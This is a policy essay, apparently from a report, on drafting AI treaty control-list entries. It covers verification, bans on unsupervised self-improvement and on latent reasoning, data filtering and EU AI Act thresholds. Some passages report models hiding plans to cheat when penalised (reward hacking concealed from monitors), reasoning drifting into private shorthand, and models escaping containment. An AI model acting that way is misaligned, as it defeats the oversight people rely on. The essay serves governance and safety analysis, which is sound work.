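Honest answers may be hard to get. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that a government might punish whistleblowers or block and alter their messages. It considers sending every employee to visit the other side's officials for the same length of time, so that nobody can tell who reported something, but concedes that this may be impractical for companies such as the chipmaker TSMC, which has around 100,000 employees. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also calls for interviews on neutral ground, whereas Scher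 and colleagues would let the researcher's home country oversee them. A researcher in a secret state programme is unlikely to admit it in front of an official from that state.

The draft's rule on surprise inspections has a similar weakness. Each country must accept up to 20 a year and open the site within 24 hours, but only if the treaty's Executive Council approves by consensus. The Council's first members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. The earlier version required only a majority of a 15-member council.

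*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible checks, including search warrants and reviews of training code, but doesn't say which research a treaty should ban. Scher notes that some are not ready to use and others may turn out to be undesirable. One option is to have an AI system read a company's code and call in a human inspector only if it finds a problem. This could protect trade secrets, but both governments would have to trust the AI system.

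### How many people could do the research

Scher and colleagues think these checks are practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. The table shows their estimates of the size of several groups, with the number of interviewers needed to see everyone once a year if each interviewer sees two people a day for 200 days.

| Group | Estimated size | Interviewers needed |
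|---|---|---|
| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | One or two |
| Technical staff at top AI companies | About 5,000 | 13 |
| People who attend top AI conferences | About 70,000 | 175 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions or tens of millions | 25,000 for every ten million people |

The figure of 5,000 comes from the contributor lists for six models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, which add up to 2,708 names. Scher and colleagues rounded this up because companies such as Anthropic and xAI do not publish enough detail to count their staff.

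These numbers support the claim that inspectors could keep track of today's leading developers, but they are weaker evidence of who could make the next discovery. The transformer paper had eight authors, and Scher and colleagues accept that a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a different form of AI. A government could also train people who have never worked for a known company or attended a conference.

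A ban would put many of the people on the inspectors' lists out of work, and a secret project could then recruit them more easily. Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center, set up in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful jobs. Paying 5,000 people $500,000 each would cost $2.5 billion a year, which the United States and China could easily afford.

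### Entries aimed at one practice

A narrower entry would leave most research alone. Lawmakers in California and Congress are already considering rules on AI systems that improve their successors, and a treaty entry on the subject might read:

> This entry covers any training run above 10²² FLOP that uses a change an AI system made to the code, data or reward, unless a named person approved that change in writing after seeing an explanation and test results. No person may approve more than 20 changes a day.

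The entry sets a daily limit because "human oversight" alone is too vague. Suppose an AI system makes 500 changes overnight and an engineer accepts them all with one click in the morning. Inspectors might disagree about whether that counts as oversight. With the limit, they can see from the log that the company needed at least 25 people to approve the changes. But the system could bundle all 500 changes into one, and a signature does not prove that anyone understood what they approved. The entry also does not cover experiments below 10²² FLOP, where an AI system could do most of its research before a person sees the result.

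Another narrow entry could protect the written reasoning that developers monitor for signs of trouble. Some designs let a model reason without readable text. In an ordinary language model, information passes up through a stack of layers, and only the chosen token goes from the top back to the bottom. In 2024, researchers at Meta and the University of California, San Diego described Coconut, a design that can skip the token and feed the top layer's numbers straight back in. An entry could cover any model in which a higher layer's output reaches a lower layer at a later step, except as a readable token. Two inspectors with the code should agree on whether a model fits. A developer could get around this wording by running the same layers many times before each token, so the entry would also need to limit how many layers the model can run per token, counting repeats.

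Training can also make readable reasoning misleading. OpenAI reported in 2025 that when it penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, the model learned to cheat without mentioning them. A treaty could forbid any reward that depends on the reasoning text, and inspectors could check whether the program that calculates the reward receives that text. But this rule would also forbid useful rewards, such as the one DeepSeek used when training R1 to keep its reasoning in one language, which made the text easier to follow. An exception for rewards that "improve readability" would bring back the disagreements that the simple rule avoids.

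A model's reasoning may still drift into private shorthand even when training rewards only the final answer. To catch that, inspectors could have another model paraphrase the reasoning and check whether the first model still reaches the right answers from the paraphrase. If its accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, the original wording probably carried information that the paraphrase lost. But this tests the finished model, so the entry would no longer be about a training method.

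The MIRI drafts have the same difficulty with distributed training. The earlier version restricts research into all "distributed or decentralized" methods, which, read literally, covers the methods used in every large training run, since all of them divide work among many chips. In the later version, the restriction depends on whether a method would enable superintelligence to be developed outside monitored sites, and inspectors could only guess at that. A better entry might cover methods for training models of more than ten billion parameters over connections slower than 25 gigabits a second. Inspectors could test for that, although the entry would also cover a company that only wants to link two of its own data centres.

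### The Wassenaar entry on intrusion software

Governments have tried to control a software technique through an international list. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of countries, now 42, that coordinate their export controls without a binding treaty. After the Arab Spring exposed how repressive governments were using Western software to spy on dissidents, Britain and France negotiated a new entry on its control list in 2013, as Hinck (2018) recounts in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*. According to Just Security, the drafters meant the entry to cover products such as FinFisher, which its maker's parent company marketed to secret police. They tried to distinguish these products from exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a flaw in a program.

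The entry first defined "intrusion software" as software designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections. The software also had to extract or change data, or alter a program's "standard execution path" to make the program run outside instructions. The entry controlled the tools for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. The campaign group Access Now blamed this split between the definition and the controlled items for some of the confusion that followed.

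In *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions … Put Security Research and Defense At Risk* (2014), Bratus, Capelis and colleagues argued that the definition confused a technique with one of its uses. Microsoft's Detours library, for instance, intercepts programs and changes how they run. Engineers use it to repair security flaws and find bugs, but it fits the definition exactly. The way BlackICE, the first personal firewall for Windows, installed itself also fits. Bratus and colleagues proposed controlling software that secretly sends people's data elsewhere without permission, because every surveillance product has to do this.

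The United States published a proposed rule in May 2015 and received almost 300 comments. Many commenters objected that the entries covered more than intended, burdened legitimate business with licences and could cripple security research, according to the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021). The United States decided to renegotiate the controls instead. Every other member had already put the 2013 controls into national law, according to an opinion piece in The Hill by a participant in the talks. The other members refused narrower language in 2016 but agreed to changes in December 2017.

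| | 2013 entry | Revised entry |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | For generating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software | For generating, commanding and controlling, or delivering it |
| Software updates | No exemption | Exempt if the product is limited to basic updates and upgrades |
| Technology for development | Covered | Covered, except when people share it to report a flaw or respond to an attack |

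The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2017) records the exemptions as new notes to the existing entries, so the broad definition stayed. The United States did not issue its own version until October 2021, almost eight years after the original entry. BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) takes 34 questions and answers to explain the rule. It says that exploits themselves are not controlled and that the usual exemption for published material applies.

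Under the revision, whether someone needs a licence to share information depends on why they share it and with whom. A researcher can send a description of an exploit to the company that has to fix the flaw, but may need a licence to send it to someone else. The UK government's export control list (2025) still defines incident response as an exchange with the people responsible for dealing with the problem. This approach suits exports because they always have a recipient. An exemption for "safety research" in an AI treaty would be harder to apply, because a company can use a method for safety in one project and for greater ability in the next, without sending it to anyone.

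It is also doubtful that the entry achieved its purpose. The EU had adopted it by 2015, yet Hinck reports continuing revelations that European companies were selling surveillance tools to Middle Eastern dictators. The entry only required a licence, so governments could still approve sales. An outright ban would have avoided that problem, but with the same definition it would also have stopped the defensive work.

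### Ideas, scientific freedom and automated research

An AI training method can make systems both safer and more capable. CyberScoop notes a similar problem with hacking tools, which attackers and defenders can both use. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems on human judgements of their behaviour, partly to make them safer. The technique later helped turn language models into popular products. If a committee had banned it to prevent new abilities, it would have lost a safety method, but exempting it as safety research would have allowed those abilities.

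Researchers have also published most of the basic methods, and no treaty can make them secret again. The MIRI draft mainly targets new discoveries, but different people can make the same discovery independently. Scher and colleagues argue that today's AI systems learn from data much less efficiently than people do, so much better methods probably exist. This is a reason both to fear further research and to expect that someone will eventually find those methods. The draft asks countries to set up a secure way to report accidental discoveries, but researchers who report a method will still know it.

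Scher and colleagues reply that a ban can slow research without stopping all of it. They would begin with funding and publication, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. This seems right for work that depends on large budgets and on researchers reading each other's papers, but less convincing for a government that can pay its researchers and keep their results secret.

Their answer on scientific freedom rests largely on precedent. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone produced it, and biologists at the Asilomar conference in 1975 voluntarily gave up some dangerous experiments. Courts have not settled whether the US Constitution permits the nuclear rule. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.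 A physical constraint also supported nuclear secrecy, since a bomb design is useless without uranium or plutonium, whereas a new training method works on chips that people already own.

Both sides cite the US controls on encryption, which lasted until 1996. Scher and colleagues take them as evidence that export law can hold back the spread of a technique. Bratus and colleagues say the controls harmed the practical progress of encryption, and note that the FBI spent three years investigating Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP. Both can be right, because the delay helped the government but harmed everyone who wanted secure communications.

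Scher and colleagues also admit that governments could abuse the power to track researchers. They would limit that power with narrow legal authority and transparency, and they argue that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more than tracking would. This reply is strong for readers who think superintelligence is close and likely to be disastrous. Others would object that tracking definitely reduces freedom, while the danger it protects against may not materialize.

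AI systems that do research themselves weaken the plan, because interviews, job records and offers of asylum work only on people. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues judged that existing models were not obviously capable of greatly speeding up the creation of superintelligence. They warned that once models could automate a large part of AI development, a treaty would have to control inference as well as training. McCandlish at Anthropic now expects AI to take over more of the research. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 fits on 16 H100s, and the draft leaves clusters that small unmonitored, so a small group could run such a model day and night to search for better methods. On larger clusters, inspectors would have to read what the models wrote, including for customers who had nothing to do with AI research.

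## Listing datasets

An annex could also restrict the data that developers train models on. The restriction would apply before training starts, like a compute limit, and could be limited to one danger, like a capability test.

### What an entry could name

An entry could name a particular collection, such as a public database of virus genomes. Inspectors would agree on what the entry covered, but anyone could copy the records into a new database with another name.

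An entry could instead depend on the share of a model's training data that is hazardous. The closest example is the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Trump later revoked. The order lowered its reporting threshold from 10²⁶ operations to 10²³ for models trained using "primarily biological sequence data", according to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* says this put biological models under more oversight than general ones.

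If "primarily" means more than half, the clause would not cover a general model trained on 15 trillion tokens, even if 300 billion of them (2%) were protein sequences. The developer of a specialist model could also avoid the clause by adding an equal amount of ordinary text, which would roughly double the training compute.

The clause's threshold also did not depend on which organisms the sequences came from. Evo 2, a 2025 genome model with 40 billion parameters, trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, which takes about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It would have been far over the threshold, although its developers had left out the viruses that infect people, animals and plants. A protein model with three billion parameters trained on 315 billion tokens, including viral proteins, would have taken 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP and been below the threshold.

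An entry could also describe a type of data:

> This entry covers any dataset created after the treaty takes effect that links changes in a virus's genetic sequence to how well the virus spreads, causes disease or evades immunity. It applies to the virus families on the treaty body's list, once a holder has more than 1,000 such measurements in total. Holders may not publish the data, and only approved researchers working at licensed sites may train models on it. These restrictions end automatically for any virus that is causing a major outbreak.

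The words "in total" stop a holder from dividing a large dataset into small ones.

### Tiers for biological data

This wording draws on *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), which sorts data into five levels by what a model could learn from it.

| Level | What a model could learn | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below; most biological data | Open |
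| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex life | Managed, with logs of use |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Accredited users |
| 3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval of each use |
| 4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the natural forms | Screening in advance |

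At the top two levels, researchers would send their code to a secure computing site instead of downloading the data. Staff would check the results before releasing them, and the weights of models trained on the most hazardous data would stay at the site.

More than 100 researchers have endorsed governing some biological data the way hospitals handle health records, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). The scope of such controls is unsettled. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security think tank, asks whether controlling data about human pathogens would be enough.

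The definitions also need to be more precise. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise US research rules for asking scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, which people judge differently. Yet their own levels cover data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model certain things. They want an independent board to replace these descriptions with specific virus families, data types and quantities, and an annex committee would have to do the same.

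### The Deep Ignorance experiment

This assumes that a model trained without the data will lack the ability. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained language models from scratch on otherwise the same data, with and without hazardous biology. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens.

They had an existing model draw up a list of suspicious terms from about 24,000 documents, then flagged any training document with at least two of the terms. The strictest filter removed all flagged documents, 8.42% of those in the main stage of training. In a milder version, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents for the final stage and approved almost half of them. The filtering took less than 1% of the training compute.

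The test was a public multiple-choice quiz on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on it, against 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that models could answer from the choices alone. In another version, where models rated each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering left their general knowledge about the same.

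The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, over ten times what earlier safeguards had withstood. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this much fine-tuning costs less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues agree that compute is a minor obstacle and expect good data to be harder to obtain. The quiz and its related datasets cost more than $200,000 to make. If O'Brien and colleagues are right, filtering protects open-weight models best when someone also controls the data that would undo it.

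Filtering did little against information supplied at run time. The filtered models did well on a 1,000-question test in which each question came with a scientific abstract containing the answer. An added safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of hazardous text helped, but it failed when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the abstracts. A model with web search could also look up missing facts, though O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could run the same search. That point is weaker if the model can combine many papers better than its user can. O'Brien has since warned in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that aggressive filtering may work for a time but will stop working as models improve.

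### What later experiments found

Filtering pretraining data has had widely varying results. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. Filtering removed a third of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, but that advantage was only 8.7 percentage points.

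Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, got a much larger effect by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. GPT-2, an early language model, had learned some French from phrases scattered through English pages, and hazardous facts can likewise be scattered through harmless documents. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a safe stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. When whole documents were removed instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Both methods worked better on larger models.

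Maiwald and colleagues found the same trend in protein models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of words. They measured how well each model's predictions of mutation effects matched laboratory results. From the smallest model to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but only 0.071 with it. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 either way.

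Fine-tuning the largest model on the missing viral families restored its lost performance for less than $80 of chip time, using at most about 0.4% of the compute used to train it. Maiwald and colleagues note that their tests measure skill with viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm.

These experiments also suggest that entries should cover viral families. Maiwald and colleagues found that removing some families had little effect on a model's performance with others, so a list of families could be fairly precise. Listing single species would not work. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that a model made up for a missing species after brief training on its close relatives. An entry for one virus would have the same gap as the Novichok entry for one compound.

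### Why removing hacking data did less

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried data filtering on a leading commercial model. It reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model in the three-trillion-parameter class, amid growing fears of AI-driven attacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data and that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%.

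Without the filter, the new model scored 57.5 points higher than its predecessor. Filtering removed 9.5 points of that gain, or 17%. Score differences shrink near the top of a test, so the 17% slightly understates the filter's effect. On the scale that capability indices use, the filter removed about 27% of the gain. The filtered model was still far better at hacking than Moonshot's previous model.

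O'Brien and colleagues suggest a partial explanation. They think filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text, which need no particular facts. Hacking skill seems to fall between the two. An attacker needs some specialist facts, but much of the work is reading code and noticing what its author overlooked. A model can learn that from ordinary programming data, since a lesson on fixing a flaw also explains the flaw. To remove the skill through data alone, an annex might have to list much of the world's software, and no company would want a model trained without it.

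Biology, too, is only partly a matter of facts. AE Studio's *CBRN risk mitigation with Anthropic* describes dangerous knowledge as entangled with useful knowledge, so nobody can teach a model biology without touching on virology. A model that reasons well enough might work out a missing fact from the biology it was still taught. Rathi and Radford's encouraging trend covers only models up to about 1/1,700 the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which are too small to show whether this happens.

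The Kimi result is one company's score on one test, and Moonshot's filter may have missed a lot of material. But a treaty that relied on the same kind of filter could fail in the same way.

### Proving what a model did not learn from

To enforce a control list entry for a dataset, inspectors have to show that a model was not trained on that dataset. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) leaves this to future research.

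Existing methods try to confirm which data a developer did use. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a scheme in which inspectors start from the same saved snapshots of the model and data logs that they could use to check a compute limit. A model predicts text especially well just after training on it, so inspectors can test whether each snapshot does this for the batch of declared text that came just before it. The checks can take as little as 1.3% of the compute used for the original training, though inspectors sometimes also have to repeat parts of that training.

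If the declared data is complete, finding hazardous documents in it is fairly easy. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests checking a random sample. If 1% of documents are hazardous, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 24,000 of 400 million documents were hazardous, inspectors would need a sample of about 50,000 for the same chance, which they could screen with software.

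Undeclared data is much harder to find. The 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used for fine-tuning would be 0.002% of a 15-trillion-token training run. If a developer slipped them into one of 1,000 logged intervals, inspectors who repeated 60 random intervals would have a 6% chance of picking the right one. Choi and colleagues concede that any efficient check will almost certainly miss a change to a few data points. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) warns that a log that starts late can hide private data as well as compute. The scheme also does not suit reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of the data during training.

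Bloomfield and colleagues propose that data owners plant realistic but false records in controlled datasets to reveal misuse. If a model later reproduced one of these records, that would be strong evidence that its developer had trained it on the data. Failure to reproduce any would not rule this out, because the developer might have removed the false records before training.

Companies would also have to disclose far more than they do now. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, calling them "incredibly secretive" about training data, partly because of competition and copyright. OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biology out of the data for its 2025 open-weight model, but outsiders cannot confirm how thoroughly.

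### Public copies and synthetic data

Maiwald and colleagues note that most of the data that would restore the protein models' abilities is already public. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore apply their controls only to new data. This is realistic, but the list would then limit future models more than present ones.

Developers could also use synthetic data to get around an entry. Chen and colleagues had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals write the harmful documents they needed to test their filters. A developer could likewise have an existing model rewrite a listed textbook, and the new text would match no title or hash on the list. An entry could cover text derived from listed data, but inspectors would struggle to prove where a paraphrased fact came from.

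Laboratory measurements are harder to replace, because a language model cannot look up the result of an experiment that nobody has done. Good datasets are also rare outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures, according to *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a summary of a US National Academies report. New measurements are therefore the best candidates for a data entry. However, some models already predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they would have to revise their levels if sequences proved to be enough.

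### The cost to science

Vaccine designers need much of the same data as someone trying to make a virus more dangerous. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) praises the proposed levels but asks how they would have worked in early 2020. Scientists published the virus's genome on 11 January that year, and a volunteer received the first trial dose of a vaccine on 16 March. A treaty that needed 270 days to take a virus off its list would have kept the controls in place until October. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions during a major outbreak, so the specimen entry lifts them automatically. But researchers also study viruses before outbreaks, when the exemption doesn't apply.

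Approval can also be slow in ordinary times. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of medical research, can take months to decide who may use human genetic data, and scientists have little chance to appeal. Bloomfield and colleagues want guaranteed deadlines, independent appeals and public money for the secure computing sites, which small laboratories could not afford to build.

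Better data might offset some of the burden of listing datasets. In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, Judd (2026) argues for managed access partly because American biological data sits in separate systems that do not work together. In *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), a group of scientists proposes narrow restrictions that governments would reassess regularly. As with open weights, if one country kept publishing the data, everyone else could still get it.

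## Combining units and writing the rule for revising them

A compute threshold misses efficient models, a capability test comes late, and a dataset entry covers one danger at a time. Drafters can combine units so that one covers what another misses, but they must then decide which measure triggers which duty and who may change the numbers. The EU's AI Act combines several units, and officials can revise its criteria with expert advice.

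### The EU's threshold and Annex XIII

The act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, a model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Erben and colleagues explain as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes a model has them once its training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. A model also qualifies if the European Commission decides it has equivalent capabilities or impact, however little compute its training used.

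The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Erben and colleagues suggest that this duty should start when the developer commits resources to pretraining, since by then it knows roughly how much compute it will use.

Along with its notification, the developer can submit arguments that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Suppose a company used outdated methods and 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model no better than free ones from two years earlier. It could submit test results to show this. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays in the class, so the burden of proof is on the developer.

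For a model that has not passed the threshold, the Commission can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. It must then consider the criteria in Annex XIII. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists the number of parameters, the size or quality of the dataset, the training compute (or its estimated cost, duration or energy use) and the kinds of input and output. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) lists the remaining criteria, which are results on benchmarks and other evaluations, and the model's reach, measured by registered users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users counts as having a high impact on the EU market.

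Apart from that last figure, the annex sets no thresholds and gives no rule for weighing one criterion against another. It is a checklist, so two officials could apply it to the same model and disagree. The list itself is a separate register of models with systemic risk, which the Commission must publish and keep up to date while protecting trade secrets. A developer whose model has been designated can ask the Commission for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The best models have been gaining 16.6 index points a year, so at that rate a model that was the strongest in the world when it was designated would be about eight points behind by then.

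The Commission can amend Annex XIII and the compute threshold through delegated acts, a kind of secondary law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have three months to object and can extend this by another three. That is quicker than the chemical convention's 270 days, but the period starts only once the Commission has chosen to act. Article 51 requires it to update the thresholds "when necessary" but sets no date for a review.

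### What the EU has done with these powers

The Commission has begun to investigate companies but does not appear to have revised anything. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It can demand documents and access to models, order corrections, and fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff at the end of July.

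The European Commission appointed the scientific panel in June. By late November the panel had helped write questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models escaped containment, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The panel was still deciding the scope of its first work on evaluations, hacking and weapons. There is no sign that it has issued a qualified alert, or that the Commission has published the register of models, amended Annex XIII or changed the threshold.

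In the spring, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had already called for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

The law does not settle whether the threshold should rise or fall. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* quotes Recital 111, which says the threshold should change to reflect "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency", although the first is a reason to lower it and the second a reason to raise it. The definition of high-impact capabilities favours raising it, because "the most advanced models" keep improving. An official concerned with a fixed danger, such as help with a biological weapon, would lower it. A treaty should therefore state what its threshold is supposed to track before it says who may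 change it.

Even a well-chosen number depends on honest reporting by developers. In November, three civil society groups wrote to EU leaders that the EU AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### A filter followed by a test

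In the EU, a developer whose model passes the compute threshold takes on the full set of duties unless it successfully argues that they should not apply. In a two-stage design of the kind Heim and Koessler recommend, passing the threshold would only trigger testing, and the results would determine whether stricter duties apply. Bommasani and colleagues also favour using compute this way, if it is used at all.

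In the example of 1,010 imaginary training runs, ten of them dangerous, the low compute threshold caught nine dangerous runs and 50 harmless ones. Suppose a capability test identifies 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If the two measures make their mistakes independently, the share of models caught by both stages is the share the threshold would catch alone multiplied by the share the test would catch alone.

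| Design | Models tested | Dangerous models listed, of 10 | Harmless models listed, of 1,000 | Dangerous share of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low compute threshold only | 0 | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| Test for every model | 1,010 | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| Low threshold, then test | 59 | 8.1 | 2.5 | 76% |
| High threshold, then test | 11 | 5.4 | 0.25 | 96% |

In the earlier example, a ban was justified only if more than half of the listed models were dangerous. Either measure alone falls far short of that share, but the two together easily exceed it, and testers examine 59 models instead of 1,010. However, a dangerous model now has two chances to be missed, so the design misses 1.9 of the ten dangerous models, compared with one for either measure alone. A high threshold raises the share of dangerous models on the list even further but excludes almost half of the dangerous models before anyone tests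 them, so a first stage should err on the side of listing too many models.

In practice, the errors of a compute threshold and a capability test are unlikely to be independent. The harmless models that pass the threshold are stronger than average, so the test is more likely to flag them by mistake. If it wrongly flagged 20% of them instead of 5%, ten harmless models would end up on the list, and the share of listed models that are dangerous would drop to 45%, too low for the ban. Deliberate evasion is a worse problem, because a developer who trains efficiently enough to stay under the threshold never faces the test, however good it is.

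Alerts like those from the EU's panel can send a dangerous model to the testing stage even if it falls below the low threshold. If whistleblowers, incident reports or public test scores brought in half of the dangerous models that the threshold missed, the design would list 8.55 of the ten instead of 8.1. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting technically skilled regulators grant quick exemptions to reduce the opposite error, listing models that aren't dangerous.

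Any two-stage design is still open to the objection that a test comes too late if training itself is dangerous. To guard against that danger, the first stage would have to stop the run until inspectors had tested earlier versions of the model.

### What experts agreed on

Schuett and colleagues ran a survey on these choices in September and October 2024, as the first reasoning models were appearing. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The averages below are for the choices that matter most for an annex.

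| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Thresholds should be future-proof | 1.47 |
| Compute alone should not decide whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Compute thresholds should pick out systems for further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

In the survey, "future-proof" meant that the thresholds should be updated often, though the survey's designers admit that some participants may have read the phrase differently. Participants preferred panels that include governments, companies and researchers (1.08) to governments acting alone (−0.42).

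They disagreed most sharply over whether any threshold should use training compute, and the split was partly between companies and everyone else. Private-sector participants leaned slightly against using compute to select systems for scrutiny (−0.17), while the others favoured it (0.79). Companies would bear the cost of that scrutiny, but they also know better than outsiders how loosely compute is related to ability. Only about a fifth of participants worked in the private sector, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

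The participants were also lukewarm about checking thresholds before training starts (0.46), compared with checking before release (1.46) or at regular intervals (1.41). The main advantage of compute is that it can be checked before training, so experts who doubted compute may not have been looking for that advantage. Participants supported consequences more when the evidence behind them was stronger. They gave 0.97 to extra risk assessments after a model passes a compute threshold, and 1.27 to a pause after a model crosses a red line, an ability that no safeguard makes acceptable. This fits a two-stage design, although nobody asked them about one directly.

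### Listing companies instead of models

A rival approach would drop the model as the thing named and list the organisation that builds it. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan set out the case in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank. They proposed spending on AI research and development as a possible trigger. In a treaty, such an entry might read:

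> This entry covers any organisation, public or private, that together with its affiliates used resources worth more than $1 billion for AI research and development in the previous year. Computing is valued at its market rental price, whoever owns the chips.

The best argument for listing companies is that much of the danger comes from what a company does as a whole. A leading developer runs strong models internally before releasing them, keeps valuable methods secret, uses one model to write training text for another and updates its products constantly. A rule about individual models has to define what counts as one model, and developers can rearrange their training to stay below a threshold. Spending is harder to rearrange, and accountants already audit it. A company entry would have covered Anthropic in 2026 even though most of its models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Brundage and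 colleagues also recommend that auditors examine whole organisations, because a system that no customer uses can still cause harm.

Bommasani and colleagues reply that small organisations, such as DeepSeek, can build influential and risky models. They add that some leading AI companies have few employees by ordinary business standards, while a test of overall size would cover giant firms in other industries that are only trying out AI. Counting AI spending instead of total revenue or staff would leave out those giant firms but would still miss small organisations that build risky models. At $2 an hour, $1 billion rents enough H100 time for about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A state laboratory could train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP for around $140 million, far below the $1 billion line, even if it reported its budget honestly. The entry would therefore not cover some of the least trustworthy developers.

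Which developers a rule covers depends heavily on whether they must meet both the company trigger and the model trigger or only one. California's heaviest duties apply only to developers that meet both, but a treaty could cover those that meet either. Inspectors would then watch the biggest companies whatever they trained, and a small laboratory would be covered if its model met the model trigger.

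### Three systems, one list of entries

Three invented systems show how the entries from earlier sections overlap.

**A very large pretraining run.** A company with a $20 billion budget uses 100,000 H100s to train a model with 400 billion active parameters on 100 trillion tokens. Pretraining takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and post-training another 10²⁵. The model predicts text very well, with a loss of 0.16 per byte, but scores only 176 on the treaty's capability index. In the biology test, it does not help novices enough to reach the pass mark.

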